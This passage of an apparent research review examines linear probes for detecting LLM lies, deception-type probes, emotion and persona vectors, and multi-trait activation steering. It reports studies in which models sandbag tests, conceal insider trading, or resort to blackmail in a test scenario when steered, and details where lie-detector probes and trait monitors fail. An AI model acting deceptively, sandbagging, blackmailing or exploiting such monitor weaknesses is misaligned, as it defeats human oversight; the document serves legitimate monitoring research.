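*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that includes both true and false answers. Three models answered yes-or-no questions while playing 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The models also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants, for a total of 8,916 answers.

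Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. A model playing a flat-earther is therefore lying when it denies that the Earth is round, even though the denial fits the character. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail this test despite measuring something sensible. The researchers defend their definition on safety grounds, because a user reads the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it.

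In the first version of the test, true answers always follow the assistant's prompt and false answers follow the character's prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. The second version puts both true and false answers after the character's prompt.

Three more tests each separate truth from another property that a reading might reflect instead. The likelihood test uses a prompt with a series of wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one. The persona belief test uses a prompt describing someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The compliance test requires the model to put its answer in square brackets and compares a correct answer that breaks this rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that follows it, "[11]".

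The table gives AUROC scores in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and for a new one by von Klinski and colleagues. A probe that scores below 0.5 tends to rank the false answer as more truthful.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
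| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once the prompt no longer revealed the label. This is strong evidence that the first score depended on the prompt or on something that accompanied it. The format of the training text also mattered. A probe trained on true and false facts without a chat format scored only 0.63 in the first version.

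Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong but obedient answer above the correct one on the compliance test. The exception was a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.96 on that test but 0.20 on the first version of the role-play test, where its ranking was mostly reversed.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance helps to explain the failures in role-play, since a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys the prompt when it answers truthfully. The table gives this only limited support. The probe with the worst compliance score, 0.03, held up best of the earlier probes when both answers followed the same prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three rival tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.17 in that setting. Some other rival that nobody has yet identified must be responsible for that low score.

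The new probe starts from the same kind of facts in chat format, half of them affirmative and half negated. To these, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The three formats have equal weight. A true answer obeys the instruction in two of them and disobeys it in the third, while a false answer does the reverse. The contamination formula gives

$$D = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

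Without the added questions, $D$ would be 1. A difference of means computed from the new data would still contain a third of the compliance direction, but logistic regression can use the exceptions to tell the two concepts apart. The new probe's perfect scores on the rival tests are unsurprising, because its training data was designed for them. Its role-play scores, which were at least 0.90 across all three models and both versions, are better evidence.

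Co-occurrence of truth and compliance in the training data is a good explanation for the compliance errors, because changing the data removed them. The directions for truth and compliance may also overlap inside the model. A classifier trained on examples where one occurs without the other can correct for either the correlation or the overlap, so its success doesn't show which of the two was present.

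### Sixteen kinds of deception

The instructed-pairs method can also be too general. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and for seven behaviours that are not deceptive, such as joking and role-play. They used each pair to train a probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B, then compared the probes' scores across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers.

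The probes fell into five clusters. The first contained the probes for white lies, evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery and tricks, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.85. Six more, including overt lies, concealment and partial truths, formed a looser cluster with an average correlation of 0.53. Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence made up the third cluster, and counterfeiting was the only probe in the fourth. All seven controls were in the fifth, which is good evidence that the shared format of the instructions did not produce all the similarity.

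A high "forgery" score is therefore poor evidence of forgery in particular, because an exaggeration would probably raise it too. Overlapping directions may cause this, but a correlation between scores is not a cosine. For probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ and activations with covariance $\Sigma$, the correlation is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}}$$

Suppose the activations have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another. Probes along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because most of the variation in both scores comes from the first axis. The clusters could come from overlapping directions, from kinds of deception that occur together in the test answers, or from one high-variance axis, as here.

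Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three cases expected by chance, and it beat the general probe in 12 of 16. The probes are therefore somewhat specific. But on several test sets many probes did well, which suggests that they share a signal for dishonest instructions of any kind.

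The general probe had a more serious problem on a benchmark that pressures models to lie about known facts. Its AUROC was 0.37, which means it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than not. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly did not.

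Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This looks like the same confusion with compliance that the square-bracket test revealed. The probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.70, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so matching a probe to a dataset gives a real but unreliable advantage.

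They also found that the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. The 71% figure doesn't establish this, because the instructions define the labels. A probe that had learned compliance, or the wording of the instructions, would depend just as heavily on the choice of instructions.

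### A better direction in the same activations

When a probe fails on new material, the model may still represent deception in a form that a linear probe could read. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

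They then expressed the activations in terms of 100 principal components of the role-play data and searched for the components that transferred best. Probes trained on the same role-play examples, but restricted to about 15 of these components, reached roughly 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the new settings, so these figures are an upper bound on the performance to expect without such labels. Still, the activations contained a much better direction that training on role-play alone had missed.

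The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set. A language model then read the most and least active examples for each component and selected the components that seemed to represent a general contrast. Using only these components raised the AUROC to 0.88 on insider trading but only to 0.66 on sandbagging. The approach is practical because it needs no labelled examples from the new setting, but Yoo and Skapars did not remove the components from the running model to check that they carried the contrasts in their descriptions.

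### Seven features out of fifty

A probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly may still use different information than the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe from 2024 whose method accounts for whether a statement is negated. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly, gave it factual statements, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False".

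A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of features, with learned directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$. The probe's score is then approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. The second used the effect that a tiny change in $f_i$ would have on the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 50 features in each ranking had 7 in common. Two random lists of 50 would share $50^2/16384$, or about 0.15 features, on average.

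The overlap is 46 times what chance would give, but 43 of the features in the first list are missing from the second. The first ranking ignores $f_i$, so it can put a feature near the top even if that feature was never active on these statements and so added nothing to any score. The second ranking estimates the effect of a tiny change to a feature, which may differ from the effect of removing it. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the probe is 86% irrelevant.

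Tiwari and colleagues therefore removed various sets of features while the model ran and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| The 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
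| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe's direction as a whole clearly affects the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone don't identify the features responsible. The sensitivity ranking alone does no better, so the 7 out of 50 figure compares two poor methods of finding those features.

In one sample of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This result does not establish that the shared features represent truth, because features that merely favour the word "True" would produce much the same pattern. The experiment also covers just one model and one layer.

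### 171 emotions and one main axis

Emotion vectors have a different weakness, because many of them share a large component. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

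Sofroniew and colleagues then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each vector, which removed what the stories had in common, such as the style of short fiction. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the principal components that accounted for half of the variance in those activations, and removed those components from every vector. This second step reduced noise in the scores but left the main findings unchanged. They think the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

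The first subtraction also means that a vector such as the one for "calm" describes how calm stories differ from the average emotional story, rather than from text with no emotion.

The largest principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance. If the vectors were spread evenly over 170 dimensions, each component would explain 0.6%. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the largest component correlated with valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) at 0.81. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated with arousal, or intensity, at 0.66.

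The valence axis has held up well in open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same procedure to a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72. The match with arousal appeared only in late layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

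van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations with valence of 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B. These are the best values over dozens of layers, which flatters them a little. In the Gemma model, the correlation nearly vanished a few layers after its peak, although the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. The correlation with arousal depended on the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories written by the Gemma model but at most 0.21 with those written by Apertus.

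Part of this structure exists before the model has processed any context. In Hollowell's replication, valence already correlated at 0.48 with the leading axis in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model starts with for each word. Finding a valence axis is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred how anyone in a text feels.

### How the shared axis raises many scores

The effect on projection scores follows from splitting each emotion's direction into a shared part and a specific part:

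$$v_e = c_e\,s + \sqrt{1 - c_e^2}\;u_e$$

Here $s$ is the shared axis, $u_e$ is the specific part perpendicular to it, and all the directions have length 1. If the shared axis accounts for 26% of the variance, the average of $c_e^2$ is 0.26, so $c_e$ is typically about 0.51 for pleasant emotions and −0.51 for unpleasant ones. If the specific parts are also perpendicular to one another, the cosine between two emotions' directions is $c_e c_f$, which is about 0.26 if both emotions are pleasant and −0.26 if only one is.

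| What the activation contains | Pleasant emotion that is present | Pleasant emotion that is absent | Unpleasant emotion that is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proud" at strength 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Five pleasant emotions at strength 1 | 2.04 | 1.30 | −1.30 |
| Pleasantness at strength 2, no specific emotion | none present | 1.02 | −1.02 |

A cosine of 0.26 can distort scores substantially when several emotions occur together. In the second row, an absent emotion scores higher than "proud" does when "proud" is the only emotion present. The third row matters for anyone who monitors a single emotion. With its signs reversed, it shows that a text that is strongly unpleasant in a general way raises "desperate" to about 1, and "guilty" and "bored" along with it. Arousal adds to the overlap, so two emotions that match on both valence and arousal typically have a cosine of 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.41,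 before counting any more specific similarity.

Hollowell measured how emotion scores move together in ordinary text, using the passages where the vectors were most active. The similarity between two vectors predicted how closely their scores moved together, with a correlation of 0.91. This fits the calculation, though some agreement is automatic. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between any two scores would equal the cosine between their vectors, whatever the vectors represented.

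Projecting $s$ out of the activation and scoring the result on the specific parts $u_e$ would remove this cross-talk. In the first row, "proud" would then score 0.86 and the other emotions 0. But pride is pleasant, so removing the shared part also discards something true about the emotion. Reporting valence once, alongside the specific scores, keeps that information without counting it 171 times.

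A separate test is needed to show whether the specific parts can identify emotions on their own. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) finds that a valence axis carries some information about sentiment but that other directions do too, so subtracting one axis probably leaves some valence in the scores. This finding is about sentiment in general and does not show whether the specific parts could distinguish fear from sadness.

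*Whether, Not Which* (2026) argues that detecting emotion in a text and naming the emotion are separable processes in language models. Its materials include clinical descriptions with no emotion words. A useful check on a "desperate" score would apply the same distinction by comparing desperate texts with equally unpleasant ones, such as sad or angry texts. Comparing them with cheerful texts would mostly test valence.

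### Whose emotion, and which situation?

The emotion vectors do pass some demanding controls. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps, and the vector for the implied emotion generally responded most strongly. In another message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changed only one digit but increased the "terrified" score in later layers, which matching emotional words alone could not explain.

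The user in that message is cheerful, however, so the score can't be measuring the user's own fear. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the score to the model's assessment of the situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the more general objection that emotion vectors may be proxies for the model's representation of a situation. Stories about desperate people also contain eviction notices, deadlines and threats, so a vector built from them could respond to such situations whether or not the model represents desperation.

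The subtractions don't rule this out, because neither neutral text nor the average story contains the situations that go with a particular emotion. Steering with the "desperate" vector makes Claude more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, but a vector for being cornered might well do the same. A researcher could separate the two by using stories in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, such as people who stay calm under an eviction notice and people who despair over something trivial.

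It can also be unclear whose emotion a score measures. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. The vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker, so a low "sad" score while the assistant is replying is poor evidence that the model has missed the user's sadness.

The researchers also tried to find an emotional state that a character keeps even while talking about something else. Their probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of scene, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The held-out dialogues came from the same generated scenes as the training data, so a probe that had learned quirks of those scenes would also have scored well on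 them.

Lists of top-scoring passages can also mislead in a smaller way, because the highlighted token is often a poor clue to what the vector measures. In Hollowell's replication, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that do not express a concept by themselves. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6% of the time. These peaks are not necessarily errors, since earlier research had found that language models gather the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names.

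### Character traits as monitors

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) builds persona vectors for 53 traits, using the same contrast of instructions that Feng and colleagues used for personality. Chen and colleagues proposed such vectors in 2025 to monitor traits such as sycophancy and making things up. According to the summary in *Whether, Not Which*, Chen and colleagues' vectors track changes in a model's personality after further training and can monitor changes during use.

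Chen and colleagues trained models on many datasets and measured how far the activations shifted along each trait's vector. The shift along a trait's own vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the trained model showed that trait. Shifts along other traits' vectors also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86. The higher correlations for the matching vectors suggest some specificity, but the ranges overlap, and a rising score on one trait can accompany a change in another.

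Training may have strengthened both traits, or it may have strengthened only one and raised the other's score because their vectors overlap (cross-talk). Measuring the behaviour directly can distinguish these cases by showing whether the model's answers express more of both traits or only one.

Telling a model to act out a trait also introduces a confound. A model told to be evil may act like a film villain, and the vector computed from its answers would then reflect melodrama as well as malice. Comparing these answers with equally theatrical ones that contain no malice would reveal this.

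A vector can also lose accuracy when the model changes persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputes trait vectors while the model plays various personas, and finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona. These differences match differences in how well probes work and in how steering affects behaviour. If the vector for one persona had a cosine of 0.6 with the vector for the default assistant, a monitor built for the assistant would register only 60% of the trait's strength, plus whatever else lies along the monitor's direction. This is a problem for safety monitoring because operators most need the monitor when the model has drifted from its usual persona.

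### When the shared axis is the target

The general score is the right one for some purposes, such as when a company wants to know whether customer messages are positive or negative and doesn't need separate scores for "proud" and "grateful". *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) averages activations over short emotional texts for each of nine emotions and takes the main axis of the nine averages. The method uses no sentiment labels for text, but the axis came within 7 percentage points of the AUROC of a classifier trained with labels. When the nine emotion words replaced the texts, the AUROC in Llama 3 was 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the axis depends on having suitable examples.

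The same reasoning applies to deception. An operator who wants a warning about any kind of dishonesty may prefer the signal shared by the probes for white lies, forgery and evasion, provided it has passed tests with sarcasm, fiction and honest answers that disobey instructions. After a warning, the operator would still have to read the conversation to find out what kind of deception it contained, if any.

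## What happens when a model is steered along overlapping directions?

A company that wants a warm but not sycophantic chatbot could add a warmth vector to the model's activations and subtract a sycophancy vector. If the two vectors overlap, these changes partly cancel out. Steering can also unintentionally change other traits. Making the vectors perpendicular helps only to a limited extent, because the model's behaviour depends on how later layers process the change.

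### What one step changes

The table again uses two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.8, 0.6)$. It shows how the projection scores and the pseudoinverse coefficients change after adding either A's direction or A's dual vector $u_A$, whose dot product is 1 with $v_A$ and 0 with $v_B$.

| Vector added | Change in projection scores (A, B) | Change in coefficients (A, B) |
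|---|---|---|
| $v_A = (1, 0)$ | +1, +0.8 | +1, 0 |
| $u_A = (1, -1.33)$ | +1, 0 | +2.78, −2.22 |

Adding $v_A$ raises B's projection score by the cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ and leaves B's coefficient unchanged. Adding $u_A$ leaves B's projection score unchanged but lowers B's coefficient by 2.22, because $u_A = 2.78\,v_A - 2.22\,v_B$.

How later layers read B determines which of these steps leaves B unchanged in the model's behaviour. If they take the inner product with $v_B$, adding $v_A$ makes the model show more of B, while adding $u_A$ does not. If they use B's own dual vector, adding $v_A$ doesn't affect B, but adding $u_A$ strongly suppresses it. The two directions alone don't determine which case applies, so a researcher has to measure the model's behaviour.

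### Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation

The most common way to prevent side effects is to make the steering vectors perpendicular before using them. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation does this one vector at a time. It keeps the first vector and removes from the second the part that lies along the first:

$$v_B' = v_B - (v_A \cdot v_B)\,v_A$$

A third vector loses its parts along the first two, and so on. In the example, $v_B'$ is $(0, 0.6)$. If B comes first, B stays unchanged and A becomes $(0.36, -0.48)$. The first concept in the order keeps its original direction, and there is usually no principled reason to prefer one order over another.

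Orthogonalising the vector for trait B against the vector for trait A removes the part of B's vector that lies along A's. If B's vector starts at length 1, the remainder has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two vectors. At a cosine of 0.87, that length is 0.49, and the remainder points 60 degrees away from the original vector for B. Researchers usually rescale the remainder to length 1, which roughly doubles any estimation error in it. For two closely related traits, the orthogonalised vector may therefore steer toward a rather different trait from the one in its label.

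### Coordination and power

The two vectors with a cosine of 0.87 come from *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. One represents "coordination", a model's willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, and the other represents "power", its desire for influence and control. The paper's method steers the model by changing an activation's pseudoinverse coefficients, which give each trait its own coordinate.

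It is tempting to credit any improvement to these separate coordinates, but the algebra rules this out if the change is an addition. Write the activation as $h = Vc + r$, where $c$ is the list of coefficients and $r$ is the rest. Adding $t$ to coefficient $j$ gives

$$V(c + t\,e_j) + r = h + t\,v_j$$

where $e_j$ is a list with 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This is ordinary steering with $v_j$. The result differs only when the researcher sets the coefficient to a target value $t$ instead of adding to it:

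$$h' = h + (t - c_j)\,v_j$$

Every activation still moves along $v_j$, but by different distances, so that they all end at the same coefficient. An activation that already has plenty of the trait moves only a little.

The paper also tests setting projection scores without using the separate coordinates. The order matters here because setting B's projection after A's moves A's projection again. Only $1-\rho^2$ of any change in A's setting remains, which is 24% when the cosine $\rho$ is 0.87.

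The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions. A trait's score is how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows that trait. The table gives averages for ten ordered pairs of traits with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. The range is how far one trait's score could move while the other stayed fixed. The unwanted variation is how much that score changed when only the other trait's setting changed.

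| Measure | Adding | Setting projections | Setting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, other trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, other trait at +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Unwanted variation | 1.51 | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 0.83 |

Most of the gain over ordinary steering comes from setting projections instead of adding to them, which alone doubles the range in the first row. The results for "wealth" and "myopia" support this. Their vectors have a cosine of only 0.03, so there is almost no overlap to remove, yet the unwanted variation in the wealth score fell from 0.57 to 0.22 both with and without the separate coordinates.

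Over-steering is a plausible reason. Adding both the coordination and the power vector at length 1 moves the activation by 1.87 along each, which may take it past the range where the model responds sensibly, whereas setting stops at a chosen point. Smaller steps may also explain part of the lower variation with setting. In the paper's basic equations, turning the dial from −1 to +1 moves an activation by one difference of means when setting and by two when adding, though the experiments recalibrated these ranges.

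The separate coordinates remove the dependence on order, and this mattered more when a language model graded written answers from 0 to 10. Setting projections then moved the scores by less than 0.2 on average, a larger loss than expected from the dependence on order. Setting coefficients moved them by 2.2 or 3.3, depending on the other trait, compared with 1.9 or 2.8 for ordinary addition. But in Qwen 3 8B, a newer model, ordinary addition had the larger average range when the other trait was at +1.

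### Warm but not sycophantic

The same paper reports an attempt to lower sycophancy and raise warmth together. The sycophancy scores below are the percentages of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer, and the warmth scores are the percentages on which it preferred the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy down | 46.0 | 26.5 |
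| Warmth up | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonal addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting coefficients | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new methods raised warmth by 12 or 13 points over ordinary addition at the same level of sycophancy. Setting the coefficients, rather than adding to them, can explain the result in the last row. Orthogonal addition's score of 42 is harder to explain because the paper doesn't define that method. By the paper's equations, adding to the coefficients with the same step sizes would have given the same 30 as ordinary addition, so the difference must come from other step sizes or from some operation outside those equations. This example is therefore weak evidence that separating the directions helps.

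Even in the best result, the model is much less warm than it was before steering. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35 points, while adding the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5. The sycophancy vector may contain a lot of warmth if the sycophantic example answers were also warmer than the others.

To control for the opposite problem in the warmth examples, the five versions of each reply, from very cold to very warm, were meant to agree with the user to the same degree. A language model checked 503 sets in which the correct reply contradicted the user and found no version that endorsed the user's belief. But the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in about 80% of the sets, so the warmth vector probably also reflects length to some extent.

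### Do perpendicular vectors give independent behaviour?

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the Big Five personality traits in two models with 8 billion parameters. They compared the original trait vectors with several adjusted versions. One adjustment, symmetric or Löwdin orthogonalisation, makes all five vectors perpendicular, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. It multiplies them by $G^{-1/2}$, where $G$ is their Gram matrix. For two vectors, it turns both outward by the same angle.

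Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the results for Llama 3. Each effect is the score after steering up minus the score after steering down.

| Trait steered | Original vectors: own effect, largest side effect | Perpendicular vectors: own effect, largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1, −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9, −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9, −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9, 2.6 (agreeableness) |
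| Extraversion | 3.0, −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0, −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3, 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7, −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1, −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2, −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The average size of the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9. In the other model, from the Mistral family, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. When Bhandari and colleagues steered openness down, fluency dropped from 3.8 with the original vectors to about 2.8 with the perpendicular ones.

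The side effects may be less persistent than they appear in this experiment. The largest possible effect is 4 and most of these values are close to it, so a moderate reduction in the push might not lower them noticeably. The decimals suggest that each score averages only eight to ten answers. The grader's general impression of an answer may also have influenced its scores on individual traits. Of the 20 side effects with perpendicular vectors, 18 fit a single pattern in which the four favourable traits rise and fall together and neuroticism moves in the opposite direction. A grader might produce this pattern simply by finding an answer hostile or incoherent.

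If the pattern is real, geometry can explain why orthogonalisation fails to remove it. If the neuroticism vector is reversed, so that all five vectors point toward favourable traits, and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, then each vector has a cosine of 0.77 with their sum. Symmetric orthogonalisation makes the five perpendicular to one another, but each still has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the sum. A model that reads general favourableness along the direction of the sum will therefore still respond to all five vectors.

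In Llama 3, two vectors adjusted by Gram–Schmidt lowered their own traits instead of raising them. Conscientiousness fell by 3.0 and extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors. But Gram–Schmidt removes only a vector's overlap with earlier vectors, so what is left can never point away from the original. A more likely cause is that they computed it with a QR factorisation, a standard method that can return a vector with its sign reversed. One of their adjusted vectors kept −1.00 of its original signal, which is what a pure sign reversal would produce.

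*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, also found a mismatch between the geometry of steering vectors and the behaviour they produce. It compared three sets of traits in three families of models. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs types were nearly perpendicular, while those for an ad hoc collection of traits overlapped more. Removing the overlap with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation had a negligible effect on behaviour. This is surprising only for the ad hoc collection, because orthogonalising nearly perpendicular vectors hardly changes them.

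### Smaller side effects in PERSONA

Feng and colleagues did not modify their overlapping personality vectors and found much smaller side effects. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Adding twice the nervous vector raised the nervous score by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale and the careless score by 15.4 points, or 18% as much.

That is far less than the projection would predict. If the two vectors are equally long, adding the nervous vector twice moves the activation $2 \times 0.60 = 1.2$ times as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector once, which raised the careless score by 81 points. So the model's carelessness can't depend simply on the projection onto the careless vector. The pseudoinverse coefficient would predict no side effect, which is closer to the result but also wrong.

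The side effects were also additive. At strength 1, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both vectors raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. In another test, each unit of the "compassionate" vector changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. But agreeableness started at 91 out of 100, so it had little room to rise.

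These results conflict with those of Bhandari and colleagues less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues report a few chosen pairs, while the table above gives the largest of four side effects for each trait. The models, steering methods and scales also differ.

Feng and colleagues also found a less predictable side effect on safety. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and the "consistent" vector, which steers towards a preference for routine and tradition, lowered it to 20.5%. Orthogonalising the trait vectors against one another does not prevent this, because refusing harmful requests isn't one of the traits.

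*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on safety-relevant behaviours in two models. Both the strength of the steering and its side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. A vector that works well in one setting therefore needs testing again in another.

### Several traits at once

Side effects are harder to manage when a researcher steers a model toward several traits at once. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines between five conversational tones in a small Llama model. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding both vectors in a pair, each of length 1, therefore moves the activation by 0.55 along each tone's direction in the first pair and by 1.46 in the second.

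The score for joint success was the geometric mean of the changes in the requested tones, counted as negative unless every one of them improved. With plain addition, it fell from 2.52 for one tone to 0.44 for two and −0.13 for three.

The paper's method finds the space spanned by all the requested traits and rotates the part of the activation inside it toward a combined target, keeping that part's length the same. It acts only on tokens whose projection points away from at least one requested trait. The joint score for three tones was still 0.02, but for three traits such as humour, empathy and deception it was 0.99, compared with 0.11 for adding the trait directions.

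This comparison does not isolate the benefit of rotation, because Ghasemi and colleagues rotated activations in every layer but applied plain addition in only a few. Their best results also combined rotation with a small amount of addition, since rotation alone steered weakly when the activation had only a small component in the rotated space.

### From one layer to the next

Perpendicular vectors at one layer need not stay perpendicular. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix:

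$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This layer turns the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. Orthogonalising the directions before the layer therefore doesn't prevent them from overlapping after it. Mixing them could be useful to the network. If warm people in its training text are usually agreeable, it may use warmth to predict agreement, even if earlier layers store the two traits separately.

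Nonlinear steps in a network add interactions between concepts that no fixed set of angles between their directions can describe. For example, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of concepts A and B, responds only when those strengths sum to more than 1. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the unit's output at 0 if B is absent, but raises it to 0.3 if $b$ is 0.8.

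Strong steering can weaken every other concept at once, including those at right angles to the steering vector, because normalisation layers rescale each activation to a standard length. If an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, the result has length 14.1. Rescaling it to 10 shrinks everything the activation already contained to 71% of its former size. This weakening may be one reason why strong steering often damages fluency.

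The side effects of steering can be asymmetric, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. With perpendicular vectors in Llama 3, steering openness changed extraversion by 3.0, while steering extraversion changed openness by 1.9.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can change the intended behaviour without being the direction the model uses for the concept. Suppose later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates. Adding $(1, 1)$ then has the same effect as adding $(1, -1)$, even though the two vectors are at right angles.

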